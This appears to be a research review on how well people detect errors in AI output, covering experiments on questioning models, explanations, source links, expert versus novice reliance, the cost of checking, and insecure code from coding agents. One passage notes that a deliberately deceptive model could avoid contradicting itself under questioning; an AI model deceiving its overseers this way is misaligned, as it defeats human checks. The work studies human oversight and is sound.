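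Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before chatting. They shifted less towards the model's answer and scored 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the others. Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model, but the planned comparison found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. People who read the arguments were also less confident in the model, which was usually right, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

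Participants gave 72 right answers where the model had been wrong. In 20 of these cases, mentioned earlier, the model gave arguments for the right answer during the chat. In another 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or did both. In six of the remaining 12, the participant learned nothing useful, and in four the participant apparently meant to give the opposite answer. In one, the participant broke the rules by consulting an outside source, and in the last the participant already knew the answer.

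Questioning therefore exposed or repaired the model's error in about a fifth of the cases where there was one.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), had much more encouraging results. Participants used a chat assistant built by the AI company Anthropic. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a test that spans school and professional subjects. The other answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. In both tasks, people using the model beat both the model alone and people without it by a wide margin.

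When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found that participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer on the exam questions and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who sent more than one message, or who reset the conversation, were less likely to be right. If careful cross-examination had produced the gains, longer conversations should have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people instead answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

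By a rough calculation, this strategy could produce almost exactly the score that people with the model achieved. People alone got 57.2% of the four-option exam questions right. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 43%. If they kept those answers and copied the model on the other 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%.

| | Exam questions | Questions on stories |
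|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best result with more elaborate prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expected if people answered what they knew and copied the rest (calculated here) | 75.6% | 72.0% |

The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions people can't answer as on the others, and it is probably less accurate. But people could also get better answers from the model than a single direct question would, so the close match on the exam questions is partly luck. On the stories, people did about 5 points better than the strategy predicts, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. One possible reason is that participants could check the model's answers against the text. Some asked it for a quotation and then looked for the passage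 in the story.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people deferred. Hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if the questioning helped. The original experiment was also small. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each for scoring higher alone (84% and 89%) than the model. They acknowledge that this made it harder to notice cases where the model fails to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which people checking a model in real life rarely do. They sometimes accepted the model's confident-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them.

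Recognizing which questions they can answer themselves helps people only if the model gets some of those questions wrong. In the chat experiment with GPT-3.5, people knew so little about the subjects that the same strategy would have given them about 78%, only slightly more than the model's 75%. They scored 71%, which suggests that they did not follow it well. Their hunches were right 60% of the time at best, so on average they lost points when they chose a hunch over the model's answer. This benefit will disappear as models come to know nearly everything their users know.

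### Why questioning misses consistent errors

Repeating a question helps detect errors when the model's wrong answers change more often than its right ones. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. The user asks again in a new conversation, and the model repeats its answer 95% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong. If the answer changes, the chance that the original was wrong rises from 25% to 73%. If it stays the same, the chance falls to 17%.

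Suppose a model is wrong 25% of the time and repeats its wrong answers as often as its right ones, 95% of the time. The chance of an error is then 25% whether or not the answer changes when the user asks again. This can happen when the model has learned a common misconception or has the relevant fact wrong, and its replies to follow-up questions rely on the same mistake. A user who gets the same reply several times will probably still become surer of it.

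People may trust an answer more because the model repeats it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT, then had them repeat the tasks using suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

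Users can also misread a change of answer. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment noticed that the model readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones. A user who objects to a right answer may therefore get the model to abandon it and take the change as proof that the answer was unreliable. Asking a neutral question in a new conversation avoids this problem but does not reveal an error that the model makes consistently.

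Recchia and colleagues expect questioning to become less useful as models advance. A model whose false beliefs fit together will rarely contradict itself, and a deliberately deceptive model could avoid doing so. They also tested whether a model could learn from the way people had questioned it. They showed GPT-3.5 one participant's conversation, told it to imitate the strategy and gave it 72 new questions. Only one participant's conversations came close to the 10-point gain they were looking for, raising the model's score from 75% to 84.9%. These conversations were long, and the researchers think they worked mainly by making the model reconsider its first answer. If so, a model that reasons at length before replying would get the same benefit without a person.

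### Explanations that contradict themselves

A reader can sometimes spot an error without asking the model anything, because its explanation undermines its answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had used facts from Wikipedia to try to fool other people. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and gave a verdict with a short explanation. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

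Each group had 16 people, who each judged 20 claims with one kind of help. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Shown with the claim | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

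Over all claims, people who read the explanation were 74% accurate and people who read the passages were 73% accurate, compared with 59% for people with no help. People took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But wrong explanations lowered accuracy by 14 points compared with no help. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed that some needed more scrutiny. The most common reasons they gave for their decisions were that an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, and that they knew nothing about the topic.

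Showing people arguments for both sides made them more accurate when ChatGPT's own verdict was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. For one false claim, ChatGPT's supporting argument gave a baseball manager's rank for career wins as third, and its opposing argument gave the correct rank, fifth. With a model that is right 78% of the time, the loss outweighs the gain. The figures in the table imply an overall score of about 69% with both arguments, 5 points lower than with the plain explanation. In the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the two arguments did not have this drawback, perhaps because people could question the model.

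Among people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation and still overruled a wrong verdict, 41% did so because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. Those who also had the passages ChatGPT had used mostly relied on them, but these were not an independent check. When the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people became less accurate too. Someone who looks up a claim in the same source the model used may simply repeat its mistake.

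Of the people who rejected correct explanations, 46% relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One participant thought she remembered hearing the false claim when she toured Alcatraz. Doctors showed the same underreliance when they kept a wrong diagnosis.

### Links to sources

In a larger experiment in August 2024, Kim and colleagues tested whether people use contradictions and sources. Each of 308 adults in the United States saw eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with answers written by GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong, which participants did not know. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to relevant web pages, some with both and some with neither.

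| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than the right ones, which explains why people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This choice of questions affected the size of the figures, but the differences between the rows still show the effects of explanations and links.

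Explanations led people to accept more right answers, but also slightly more wrong ones. With links, people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, though they still accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's sources.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source, and participants clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the model was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time and accepted the wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had links but did not click answered correctly 24% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more often.

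Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted the wrong answer in 70% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83% when it did not. Contradictions thus helped people reject wrong answers, but most people missed or disregarded them, although the explanations were short and required no special knowledge. The comparison rests on only three questions with contradictions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

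The smaller ChatGPT study had similar results. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 initial tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with the error in nine of those. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer despite a ChatGPT mistake in 11 cases, and in seven of them they had looked at sources. One participant had accepted an answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then found out from the sources that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

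GPT-4o is now more than two years old. Palod and colleagues used a 2025 model, but their participants could not look anything up, so that experiment doesn't show whether people check newer models' sources more carefully.

### Twenty minutes of web research

Perhaps people would catch more errors with more time and a stronger reason to check. For their other experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well on a trial version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with 12 on each of contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. The researchers had reworded the legal and medical questions so that people could not find them online. For each question, participants read a step-by-step answer by GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They could not use other AI tools. GPT-4, a 2023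 model, was right on exactly three quarters of the questions.

Half of the participants also got a guide, six questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The guide made no significant difference. People with it scored 73% and people without it 74%, about what both groups would have scored by copying GPT-4 every time. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the guide did slightly worse (72% against 74%). In the second wave, the researchers added a $15 bonus for the most right answers and changed the instructions, and the difference disappeared.

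If people kept 90% of GPT-4's right answers, for example, a score of 74% would mean they corrected about 26% of its wrong ones. The guide did not make people significantly more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but it made them less confident when GPT-4 was right.

Participants gave their probabilities before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they read it and after their research. The research made them more confident in the answer even when it was wrong, and the bonus group was no exception. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of its claims.

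One of the Lojban questions shows how this can happen. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both options began with the same words, and GPT-4 explained correctly that these meant "At the funeral, I". Confirming this doesn't help a participant choose, because the choice depends only on the verb, which means weeping in one option and screaming in the other. A wrong answer can contain just as many true statements of this kind as a right one, and each one a person confirms makes the whole answer look more reliable.

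The guides had the same weakness. One of the six suggestions for this question was to check the shared opening words. Experts reviewed the guides for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 28 of the 72 suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. They approved only about half of even the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

Besides confirmation bias, misleading material online may explain some of the rise in confidence. If GPT-4 went wrong on questions where that material is misleading, even an impartial search would have supported its error. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody in the two main groups researched a question without first seeing GPT-4's answer.

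A separate group of ten people did the same tasks with web search alone and also scored 73%. People who had both GPT-4's answer and the web did no better than people with only one of them. If they had been able to tell which to believe on each question, they should have done better. Scores varied much more among the ten than among the people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main groups, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have pulled people towards its score, helping people who were weak at research and holding back stronger ones. This is tentative because the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

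The researchers also trained GPT-4o to imitate the two best participants, using 72 records of their searches. On 362 test questions, it did no better than when asked directly. A system that split an answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet into separate facts and checked each one with a web search brought no improvement either.

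## Whether novices overrely on AI more than experts do

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier work as finding that experts discount even superior recommendations, while novices follow poor ones without enough scrutiny. This pattern doesn't determine which group does worse with a model. A novice who accepts every answer matches the model's score, while an expert who rejects a third of the answers may score higher or lower, depending on which ones they reject.

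Studies can compare novices and experts on three separate measures: how much AI output they accept, how well they tell right output from wrong, and how far their assisted scores fall below the model-alone score. Studies also define expertise differently. Some compare trained professionals with members of the public, while others compare specialists with doctors from another field or with junior colleagues, who are novices only relative to their seniors.

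### Who accepts more output

People with less expertise usually accept more AI advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals, who often made forecasts at work, with 301 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then all saw the same advice and could revise their estimates. The researchers told some people that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

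The professionals gave the advice less weight than the public did, moving less than 30% of the way towards it on average. The public gave it more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it, but the professionals heavily discounted it whatever the label. The professionals seem to have preferred their own judgement to advice from any source, rather than distrusting algorithms in particular. As Logg and colleagues acknowledge, the two samples probably differed in more than expertise.

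In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference with GPT-4. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Everyone first completed a short training module. The researchers chose the tasks so that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time.

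The table compares participants' results working alone with their results when they saw GPT-4's verdict without an explanation. Chen and colleagues report the scores and how often people were wrong when GPT-4 was wrong. The column for right verdicts is calculated here from those figures.

| | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors alone | 75% | 52% | 69.6% |
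| Public alone | 78% | 54% | 71.4% |
| Tutors with the verdict | 79% | 66% | 70.3% |
| Public with the verdict | 87% | 76% | 74.2% |

Participants often agreed with GPT-4 even without seeing its verdict, because there were only two possible answers. Seeing the verdict increased the public's agreement by 9 points when it was right and 22 points when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 14 points for the tutors. The public therefore overrelied more than the tutors, who underrelied more.

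Experts' opinions of AI may not predict whether they follow its advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, some human-written advice was labeled as coming from AI. The radiologists rated the AI-labeled advice as lower in quality, while the other doctors did not. However, the label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses.

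People without expertise don't accept everything either: the chatbot users in the Oxford study passed over right diagnoses at least half of the time.

### Who tells right output from wrong

Experts usually overrely on AI less than novices do when their training bears directly on the cases. The clearest evidence is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly.

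| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers corrected more than twice as many wrong AI suggestions as the inexperienced readers, but moderate experience helped very little. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so the very experienced readers were not simply more sceptical of every suggestion.

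A smaller experiment also found that AI errors misled less experienced people more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as normal without the AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

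Some of the AI's false marks were on harmless variations in artery shape that can look like an aneurysm. The very experienced readers may have recognised these variations, while the others had little basis for doubting the AI's mark. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

Experts' advantage also appears with risk estimates from a language model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiologists at different stages of their training. When the patient had cancer, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees. Those who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging did about as well with misleading estimates as with accurate ones. Part of this difference comes from skill at the task rather than resistance to bad advice, because early-stage trainees put only 44% of the cancers in the correct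 category even with accurate estimates.

Gaube and colleagues found a weaker advantage for experts. Each doctor received right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Radiologists were better at recognizing bad advice. The gap between their ratings of right and wrong advice was two and a half times as large as the other doctors'. Radiologists were less likely to give the wrong diagnosis on both cases with wrong advice (28% against 42%) and more likely to get both right (28% against 17%). But wrong advice lowered both groups' accuracy by similar amounts.

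These percentages overstate how many doctors the advice misled. Every case came with advice, so the percentages include doctors who would have missed the diagnosis anyway, and there are probably more of them among non-radiologists.

The tutoring experiment conflicts with these results. The tutors accepted fewer wrong verdicts than the public, but also fewer right ones. The group averages give a *d′* of about 0.4 for both, so the tutors were less willing to agree but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. A likely reason is that their training gave them no advantage at this task, since without AI they scored no higher than the public.

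### Knowledge to test an answer, and beliefs that get in the way

An expert can compare a model's answer with what she already knows. If the two conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Suppose an accountant and a first-time freelancer both ask a chatbot whether the freelancer can deduct the full cost of a desk, and the rule changed last year.

Suppose an accountant and a freelancer ask a model about tax rules, one of which has changed. If the model gives the new rule, the accountant may reject it because she remembers the old one, while the freelancer accepts it. If the model gets the maximum deduction wrong, the accountant will probably notice and the freelancer won't. Because the accountant checks answers against her memory, she catches some of the model's errors but also rejects some of its correct answers. The freelancer has nothing to check against, so he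 does as well as the model on questions like these.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Those who dismissed the advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study outside medicine, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates and could change their own. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one in only 1.7%.

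Players' own beliefs hurt them most when an AI agreed with them. When one of the two AI teammates repeated the players' wrong first answer, the players failed to adopt the other's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Highly skilled teams were particularly prone to this, which Gor and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in their first answers. On another type of question, players could stop an AI teammate from answering, and eight of the nine teams gained points on average by doing so. The exception was a strong team that silenced its AI teammates too readily.

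Still, the teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. The organisers chose questions to be hard for both, but in different ways, so the players often knew the answers that the AI systems got wrong. The tournaments had no novices, so they can't show whether less skilled players would have trusted the AI more.

There is also some evidence that people need a firm view of their own to weigh a model's arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, advisers, mostly chatbots, argued for either the right or the wrong answer to a puzzle. They were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer with people who had been very confident in their first answer, but there was no detectable difference with the others. The puzzles were hard (students in a preliminary test got only 47% right), so a confident participant was not necessarily an expert.

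Non-experts also favour their own judgement. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own, although they had not yet seen the information they would use to make their estimate. Expertise probably strengthens this preference by giving people more reason to be confident. Tutors who score no better than the public may have gained the confidence without the knowledge.

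### Who ends up further below the model

Either novices or experts can end up further below the model's score, depending largely on whether the experts are better than the model. In the tutoring experiment, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time. Tutors who saw its verdicts scored about 10 points lower than GPT-4, and members of the public who saw them scored about 6 points lower. This difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the public scored significantly higher than the tutors on average across all five versions of the task, which included one without AI and three with explanations.

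Logg and colleagues also found that the public forecast more accurately than the professionals when both received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. When the advice was labelled as coming from people, the two groups were about equally accurate. The advice was good on one of the three forecasts and fairly good on another, so discounting it usually made people less accurate. On the third, it gave only a 12% chance of an event that did happen.

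The mammography experiment suggests the opposite. The AI's suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 mammograms after the first ten. At the rates in the table above, inexperienced readers would score about 62% on those mammograms, 8 points below the suggestions, and very experienced readers would score about 71%, slightly above them.

In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, a doctor who copied all the advice would have gotten six of the eight cases right. Of the doctors who were not radiologists, 28% got four or fewer right, compared with 3% of the radiologists. Only 4% of the non-radiologists got all eight right, compared with 13% of the radiologists.

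A simple calculation shows how the same habits can lead to both results. Suppose that without the model, an expert is right 80% of the time and a novice 30%. When the model contradicts them, the expert accepts half of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, while the novice accepts 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The doctors in the kidney trial accepted about the same share of right answers as this expert. The calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent of the expert's and the novice's, and that nobody changes a right answer when the model gives the same one.

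| Model-alone score | Expert with the model | Novice with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% (11 above the model) | 68% (2 below) |
| 90% | 87% (3 below) | 87% (3 below) |
| 98% | 89% (9 below) | 95% (3 below) |

In every row, the expert is much better than the novice at telling right answers from wrong ones. This lets her beat the weakest model by a wide margin, but the strongest model makes almost no errors for her to catch, and she rejects half of its right answers that contradict her own. The novice barely judges the answers and stays close to the model throughout.

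The calculation keeps the expert's habits fixed as the model improves. It also overstates how well real novices do, since they are often much less willing to accept right answers than the novice in this example. Of the members of the public who had GPT-4's verdicts, 13% still disagreed when the verdict was right.

### Whether expertise predicts who gains

One might expect novices to gain more from AI than experts do, because they have more room to improve over working alone. Some studies with small samples or easy cases support this.

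In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors who were not radiologists benefited from correct advice that came with an explanation. The radiologists already diagnosed most cases correctly, so they had little room to improve. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 experiment, radiologists' accuracy was 75.4% without AI assistance and 78.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The least experienced readers gained most.

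The largest study of this question, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), did not find that novices overrely on AI more than experts do. It used data on 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment in which the AI's predictions gave no average benefit. Averaged over 15 kinds of finding, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from raising their error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4 points.

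Yu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from three characteristics: whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging, or had used AI tools before. They then split the radiologists into a half predicted to gain more from AI and a half predicted to gain less. The first half gained 0.07 points and the second gained 0.09, so the characteristics did not predict who would gain more. When the radiologists were split by their actual response to AI, the half that responded best gained 0.47 points and the other half lost 0.36.

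Skill at the task didn't reliably predict the gains either, although a careless analysis would have found that it did. Suppose a radiologist misreads several X-rays one day through bad luck. She will probably do better on her next reading, with or without AI. If researchers use the bad readings both to classify her as weak and to calculate her improvement, they will mistake this recovery for a benefit of AI.

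Yu and colleagues used separate patients to measure each radiologist's skill and her gain from AI, and found no significant relationship between the two overall. When they used the same patients for both, each extra point of unassisted error appeared to bring an extra 0.36 points of gain. Studies that group people by their unassisted scores and report that the weakest gain most can make the same mistake, but studies that group people by training or years of experience avoid it.

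The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more than these characteristics of the radiologists. When a prediction was within 20 points of the probability given by the panel of specialists, seeing it reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, seeing it raised the error by 17 points.

These findings are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, who found that experience protected readers from wrong suggestions. Yu and colleagues measured gains across right and wrong predictions combined, so experts may have caught more errors but also rejected more right predictions, with little net difference. Their participants were also all practising radiologists, with a median of six years of experience, so the experiment may be weak evidence about how radiologists differ from people who have never read an X-ray.

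Reviews of many studies don't resolve the disagreement. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pooled studies of three-dimensional breast X-rays, found no significant gain from AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that, after accounting for the type of scan, junior doctors with AI did worse than senior doctors with AI. Yu and colleagues similarly found that radiologists who were more accurate on their own were generally still more accurate when they had the AI's predictions.

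## What it costs to check AI output in cybercrime, fraud, chemistry and biology

An expert may notice that an answer is wrong because it conflicts with what she knows. Someone without that knowledge has to check it another way, such as by running the program a model wrote or by cooking its recipe and tasting the result. Checking takes time and sometimes money, and isn't always worth it.

### When a check pays

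A check pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

chance that the output is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a bookshop owner asks a model for a spreadsheet formula that calculates the sales tax on a year's invoices, and there is a 10% chance that the formula is wrong. Calculating the tax on three invoices by hand would take her five minutes, worth about $3, and would reveal a wrong formula nine times in ten. Correcting a year of wrong invoices would cost her $400. The check would save her 0.1 × 0.9 × $400, or $36 on average, so it is worth the $3 of her time.

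She also asks the model why the pear tree in her garden is dying, and its answer again has a 10% chance of being wrong. A laboratory test costs $60 and finds the cause half of the time. Treating the tree for the wrong disease would waste $80. The test would save only 0.1 × 0.5 × $80, or $4, on average, so she should skip it and follow the model. If she owned an orchard and stood to lose a $5,000 crop, the same test would save $250 on average and be worth paying for.

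A check is worth doing if the model's error rate is higher than the cost of the check divided by both the loss from an error and the chance of catching it. For the formula, that threshold is about 0.8%, or one wrong answer in 120. For the garden tree it is 150%, so the test would not be worth doing even if the model were always wrong. As models improve, fewer checks are worth doing, and a user who accepts an occasional error to save time may be making a sensible choice. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) similarly argues that nobody can say whether people overrely on a system without first working out how much checking would be best.

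The rule doesn't account for checks that lead someone to reject a right answer. The resulting loss has to be subtracted from the saving. In the web research experiment by Recchia and colleagues, these losses roughly cancelled out the gains from correcting errors.

People seem to follow roughly this rule, though not consciously. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that they weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain from it. This could explain why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance, since many of them don't make checking any easier. But users have to guess the quantities in the rule, and someone who finds an answer convincing will underestimate the chance of an error.

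### What makes a check cheap or expensive

The most obvious thing that makes AI output harder to check is a slow result. A programmer sees within seconds whether a program runs, while someone growing a plant or a culture may wait weeks. Until then, the user can't learn from the result and may build further steps on a wrong answer.

A failed experiment also uses up materials and equipment time, and the experimenter may have to start over, whereas running a faulty program on a copy of the data wastes almost nothing.

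Failures also differ in how clearly they show their cause. An error message often gives the line of code that caused it, but a home brewer whose beer turns sour after three weeks can't easily tell whether the recipe, the yeast, the temperature or the cleaning was at fault. So he doesn't know whether the model's instructions were wrong.

Testing AI output may also be dangerous. Chemicals can injure the tester, and if a criminal tries the output on a real victim, the victim may notice and go to the police.

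The table compares the domains on these four properties. The entries are broad judgements, and tasks within each domain vary a great deal.

| Task | How fast the result comes | What a failed try costs | Whether failure shows its cause | Danger or exposure in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program work | Seconds to minutes | Almost nothing | Often, through an error message | Little |
| Making a program secure | Often only after an attack | Can be large, and may fall on other people | Rarely in normal use | Little |
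| Practice hacking challenge | Immediately | Some time | Success is clear, but the reason for failure often isn't | None |
| Intrusion into a live system | Minutes to days | May alert the defenders | Often unclear | Detection and prosecution |
| Fraud and persuasion | Minutes to weeks, when the target responds | Little for each message | Poorly, since silence has many explanations | Targets may report the sender |
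| Chemistry and biology | Hours to weeks | Materials, equipment time and labour | Often ambiguous without training | Injury, and attention from suppliers or authorities |

### Code that works but is not secure

Software is harder to check than it looks, because running a program shows at once whether it does its job but not whether an attacker could abuse it. A program that imports documents may handle every ordinary file correctly and still let a specially made file overwrite data elsewhere on the computer.

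*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often working code is insecure when it comes from current coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code by themselves. Its 450 tasks were built from 150 security flaws in real software. Each task described what the code should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests checked separately whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%.

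For every agent, at least 65% of the working programs failed the security tests. A user who ran those programs would have seen nothing wrong. The agents could run the code and write their own tests, but agents that took more turns did not produce more secure code.

These figures don't apply to AI-written code in general. The tasks come from places where human programmers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest ones. One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Max, helped write the tests, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes it, although the model scored in the middle of the group. Other benchmarks also show that working AI-written code is often insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the working code its agents produced contained flaws an attacker could exploit. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods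 for improving AI-written code, cites another benchmark in which attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs.

Users missed such flaws in an older experiment. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people who had an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, with 14 people who had none. Everyone could search the web. One of the five tasks was to write a function that signs messages so that the recipient can verify the sender. On that task, 3% of people with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 21% of those without it. On another task, 36% of people with the assistant left a database open to a common attack, compared with 7% of those without it.

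In a study of people writing code with and without an AI assistant, one participant got code from the assistant that would not run, worked out from the error message what was missing, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed them. The tests were an easy check and correctly showed that the code did its job, but they did not cover security, and the code was insecure. Another participant said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. The assistant users who wrote secure code usually trusted the assistant less and had edited its output heavily.

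The evidence that assistants make people's code less secure is weaker than this suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, summarised in *GenSIaC* (2025), 58 students wrote a program in C. Those with a Codex assistant wrote code that worked better and had security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without.

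There is little newer evidence from people. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Biolo, Tezza and colleagues describe a trial they are preparing of how well developers repair security flaws with a model's help. They expect the model to cause more "fake fixes", repairs that pass the tests a developer can see but leave the flaw in place. In a pilot with eight doctoral students and GPT-4o mini, however, the students made two fake fixes without the model and none with it. Each condition had only 16 submissions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

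Asking a model to repair its own code is not yet a reliable substitute for checking it. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that models fixed their own security flaws about half of the time when asked, and leaves open whether a non-expert could trust the result. Someone who can't tell whether a fix worked still needs another way to check it.

How much a hidden flaw matters depends on who bears the loss. A company loses a great deal if a flaw leaks its customer database, but someone who needs a program to work only once, and doesn't care if others can abuse it, may lose nothing. For that person, a quick run of the program is nearly a complete check.

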